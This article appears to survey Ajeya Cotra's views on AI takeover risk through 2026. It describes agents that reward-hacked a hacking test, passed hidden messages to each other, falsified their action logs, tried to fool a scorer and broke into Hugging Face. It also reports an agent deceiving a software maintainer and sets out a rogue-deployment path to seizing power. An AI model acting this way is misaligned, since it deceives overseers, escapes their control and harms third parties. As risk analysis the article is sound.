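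Cotra disagreed with the interviewer's suggestion that a misaligned AI would be a bigger problem for alignment research than for other protective work. Such an AI could also have a reason to do poor work on biodefense, for example, to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon. If people check everything it produces, they lose much of the speed that makes it useful, but if they check too little, they may give it the means to take over. Cotra was still fairly hopeful that people could get useful work out of early systems, even untrustworthy ones, by restricting and monitoring them.

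### The missing commitments

Cotra told the interviewer that if the companies' plan failed, the most likely reason would be that they never carried it out on a large scale, rather than that alignment was too difficult. A company might have AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and assign only 100 of them, or 0.1%, to safety. That might be more than the company's human safety staff had ever been, but it would be very little compared with the speed of progress. The companies had made no quantitative commitments about how much of their AI labor would go to safety, and at crunch time they would be under tremendous pressure to stay ahead of their competitors.

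Cotra saw no easy way to force the companies to spend half their computing power on safety. If they agreed among themselves to do it, they might break antitrust law. If a government required it, somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research, and Cotra thought regulators lacked the technical expertise. She hoped companies would raise the share steadily as AI improved, so they wouldn't need to make a huge change at the last moment. She also wanted everyone to develop AI more slowly. If there were a clear warning that a one-year transition was about to begin, she would vote to stretch it to ten years or more.

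The failure Cotra considered most likely closely resembles the case she examined in 2022, in which companies race forward with only a naive safety effort. In 2023, the public's caution gave her some hope of avoiding such a race. Two and a half years later, the companies had a plan that could make their safety effort much more than naive, but they had not committed the resources it would need. The risk therefore depended heavily on decisions they had yet to make.

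Cotra did not give a probability of takeover, extinction or existential catastrophe in either interview. She ranked the ways the companies' plan could fail, but didn't estimate how likely it was to fail at all. Suppose neglect accounted for 60% of failures. The chance of the plan failing through neglect would then be 12% if its overall chance of failure was 20%, and 48% if its overall chance was 80%. Even if the plan failed, a takeover would not be certain. Cotra hoped, for example, that if AI systems refused to help with safety, companies would have to disclose this widely enough to change policy. People would then have to slow down and do the work themselves, which she still called "a bad world".

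## In 2026: faster progress and the first serious incidents

Cotra came third among more than 400 participants in AI Digest's survey forecasting AI progress in 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Her forecasts for 2026 looked too cautious within weeks.

On 14 January she forecast the year-end time horizon on METR's software tasks. A time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes about half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the longest time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. If that trend continued, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, because she thought progress might recently have sped up, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

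Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. By August, she was also unsure about her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* that she had first counted it as plainly wrong but then found the case more ambiguous.

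This record is only weak evidence about takeover. A forecaster can make dozens of predictions about next year's test scores and learn from the mistakes within a year, but nobody can do that with takeover, which has never happened. People who agree about capabilities can still disagree about the danger. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, from February, Cotra noted that even relative skeptics of existential risk often expect human-level AI within five or ten years. She suspected they differed from her mainly in expecting it to transform the physical world slowly.

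In *Science and speculation*, from May, Cotra recalled an essay arguing that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. She strongly disagreed with it about the risk, but was more sympathetic to it than most people who share her level of concern.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, mostly between 7 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. None of the three took payment from OpenAI.

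Cotra described the incident in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on 1 September (*Ajeya Cotra*, Dwarkesh Podcast). OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30–40% of the tasks impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist with tasks that looked impossible, and many of them began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store.

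Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the cheat would have worked immediately. Instead, groups of dozens to hundreds of agents spent days trying to study the scorer, replace impossible tasks with easier ones and falsify the records of their own actions. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them to learn more about the scorer. The investigators found only about half a dozen agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

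In late August, Cotra published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on her blog, *Planned Obsolescence*. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, and perhaps some stray notes, but the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. She had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. She had not seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehavior before, but in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another.

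She was also struck by what she called altruism. Agents volunteered for some experiments on the scorer that could ruin their own attempts and help only the others, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to. The word may be too generous, since many of the volunteers had little of their budget left or had reasoned that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the cheat's answer. The agent that first proposed one set of experiments backed out of a riskier version when its own turn came. Cotra agreed that the altruism had limits, since agents accepted a loss only when it helped the others a lot.

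Cotra herself pointed out a weakness in the investigators' account. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model had taken part in the attack. She didn't think it had deliberately withheld anything, but said it would have been very hard to tell if it had.

### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging the incident's severity, not estimating the probability of takeover. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, large numbers of agents worked together for days on projects that might have taken weeks to produce results.

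She also wrote that leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within six months, meaning copies that run inside an AI company without its staff knowing. Some readers took her to mean a takeover within six months, so on 30 August she expanded the post to explain the steps that would have to follow. The hidden agents would recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its AI development as staff handed over more of the work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems, and the agents could use this dependence to seize power. She called this sequence plausible but gave no probability for any of the later steps. In the interview she said that a rogue deployment might already be possible, and that much better security might prevent it.

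Two aspects of the July agents' behavior made Cotra more worried about their successors. The agents worked hard to get better internet access in case it proved useful, which is how an AI with almost any goal would behave according to the 2022 argument. They also paid almost no attention to people, which Cotra found comforting but thought could easily change. The agents had planned around an automated scorer because the paper described one, and if it had described human reviewers, they would probably have worked just as hard to fool those. "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get," she told Patel, since later agents may hide what they do from people, and companies may keep quiet about what they find.

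She proposed several remedies, while warning that they wouldn't be enough:

- Companies should remove training tasks that reward cheating, because penalties for the cheating they catch may teach models to hide the rest.
- They should keep the tools that detect misconduct separate from the ones that assign rewards, for the same reason.
- Outside experts should check whether companies follow their stated principles for training.

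She opposed stopping tests of hacking ability, because people would then not know what their models can do. She also opposed OpenAI's decision to shut away the main model involved, because it kept researchers from finding out why the model had behaved as it did.

### How the 2022 argument fares

Cotra thinks the models of 2022 were too limited to test her argument, but that those of 2026 are not. The July agents recognized they were being tested, studied how the scorer worked and made backup plans for fooling it.

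There is good evidence for flattery too. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Cotra had argued that rewards from human judgment would encourage this kind of behavior. AI has also deceived people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) quotes at length from a UK AI Security Institute incident report about an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to win over the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

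It is less clear what the agents wanted. Patel asked why they cared so much about a test that could no longer change them through training. Cotra replied that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless, so companies would discard it and keep models that try hard everywhere. This supports her 2022 view that training selects for behavior without determining the motive behind it, but it doesn't settle Alex Turner's objection that models need not want reward. Most of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks, so their conduct doesn't show whether they would have cheated if they could have succeeded honestly.

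The agents may also have learned some of this behavior in training. According to OpenAI's report, earlier training had directly rewarded some attempts to break out of the test environment, and probably also the use of the software store as a message board. Cotra thought this explained part of what happened, but not the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training.

Not every break-in would support the 2022 argument. If testers told a model that it was in a simulation when it was really connected to the internet, and it broke into a real system without trying to hide anything, that would be reckless and dangerous, but a different failure from knowingly deceiving overseers. But the case would be a weak test of whether the model would hide its actions, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation has little reason to hide them.

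A fall in misconduct would be hard to interpret too. If newer models attacked less often in the same test but said more often that they were being tested, they might be safer, or they might behave better only when they recognize a test. Cotra had pointed out this ambiguity in 2022, and because of it, such a result wouldn't count strongly for or against her argument.

The July agents don't fit the original story well, because Alex passes every safety test and waits until a takeover attempt is likely to succeed. The agents left thousands of messages where investigators could read them, and when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's computing system on 19 July, they were so conspicuous that OpenAI quickly shut them down. They may have been less capable than Alex, but Cotra thought they already had the skill to be less conspicuous and lacked only a reason. She couldn't test this without access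 to the main model.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures the real issues. But when he describes agents that volunteer to fail for the sake of others, he concedes that it's hard to see what other words to use. A commenter on Cotra's post described the behavior more simply, saying that the system is trying very hard to complete its task and that sending messages or hiding information happens to help.

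Cotra's answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to talk about a system's goals if that helps predict its behavior. People already do this with ants and corporations. She added that agents' motives may be as foreign to humans as an ant's, so it would be a mistake to assume they want what a person in their place would want.

Much of the 2022 argument still holds under the simpler description, because it requires only a goal that more power would serve. But how long the goal lasts also matters, because Cotra's path to takeover requires hidden copies that continue without fixed budgets. The July agents had such budgets and planned around them.

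*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Cotra's account and argues that seizing military power would be much harder than she and others suggest. Steckler takes escapes and hacking seriously but doesn't regard them as early stages of a war against governments. The attack on Hugging Face can't settle this disagreement, since the agents never tried to gain power over people.

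### Faster research at Anthropic

On 6 November, Cotra wrote that a new METR report, which she had not worked on, was the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and much bigger than the attack on Hugging Face. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra explained why doubling the overall pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers much more than twofold.

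Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra progress. For the overall rate of progress to double, methods would have to improve three times as fast if they used to account for half of progress, or two and a half times as fast if they used to account for two thirds. Cotra also estimated 2.5–3 times, but widened the range to 2–3 because METR's figures were uncertain.

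Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple model in which the two matter equally:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power, the increase in labor has to be the square of the speedup, or about 4–9 times. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra therefore settled on roughly ten times, but stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve. She compared a tenfold increase in labor to every researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world, which is better than having ten times as many researchers because large teams waste effort.

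Squaring also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The table below, which is not Cotra's, applies her first two steps to each of these figures. It assumes that better methods previously accounted for between half and two thirds of progress and that AI caused the whole speedup.

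| Overall progress | Finding better methods | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.15–1.2 times as fast | 1.3–1.4 times as much |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6–1.8 times as fast | 2.6–3.2 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5–3 times as fast | 6–9 times as much |
| 2.9 times as fast | 3.9–4.8 times as fast | 15–23 times as much |

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. Still, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15–1.3 times in 2026.

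### What this implies for takeover

The November post is mainly about timelines. In its subtitle, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A year earlier, she had expected AI to surpass the best human experts at remote work in the early 2030s. The new evidence makes a much earlier date more plausible, but she calls the extrapolation naive, so it is not her median forecast.

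The finding could raise or lower the risk of takeover. Crunch time may come sooner and be shorter, which would leave less time to find out whether models can be trusted. In the September interview, Cotra said that very fast progress would give hidden agents an advantage over people, though she didn't think slower progress would guarantee that anyone caught them. Faster research could also speed up safety work, if companies assign enough of their AI labor to it. A faster pace isn't evidence about the models' goals, and METR assessed the two separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

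As far as is known, Cotra did not herself give an overall probability of AI takeover in 2026. Her post on the attack and the September interview don't contain one. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the figure of about 10% for a takeover within the next year, which circulated in November, came from Paul Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board.
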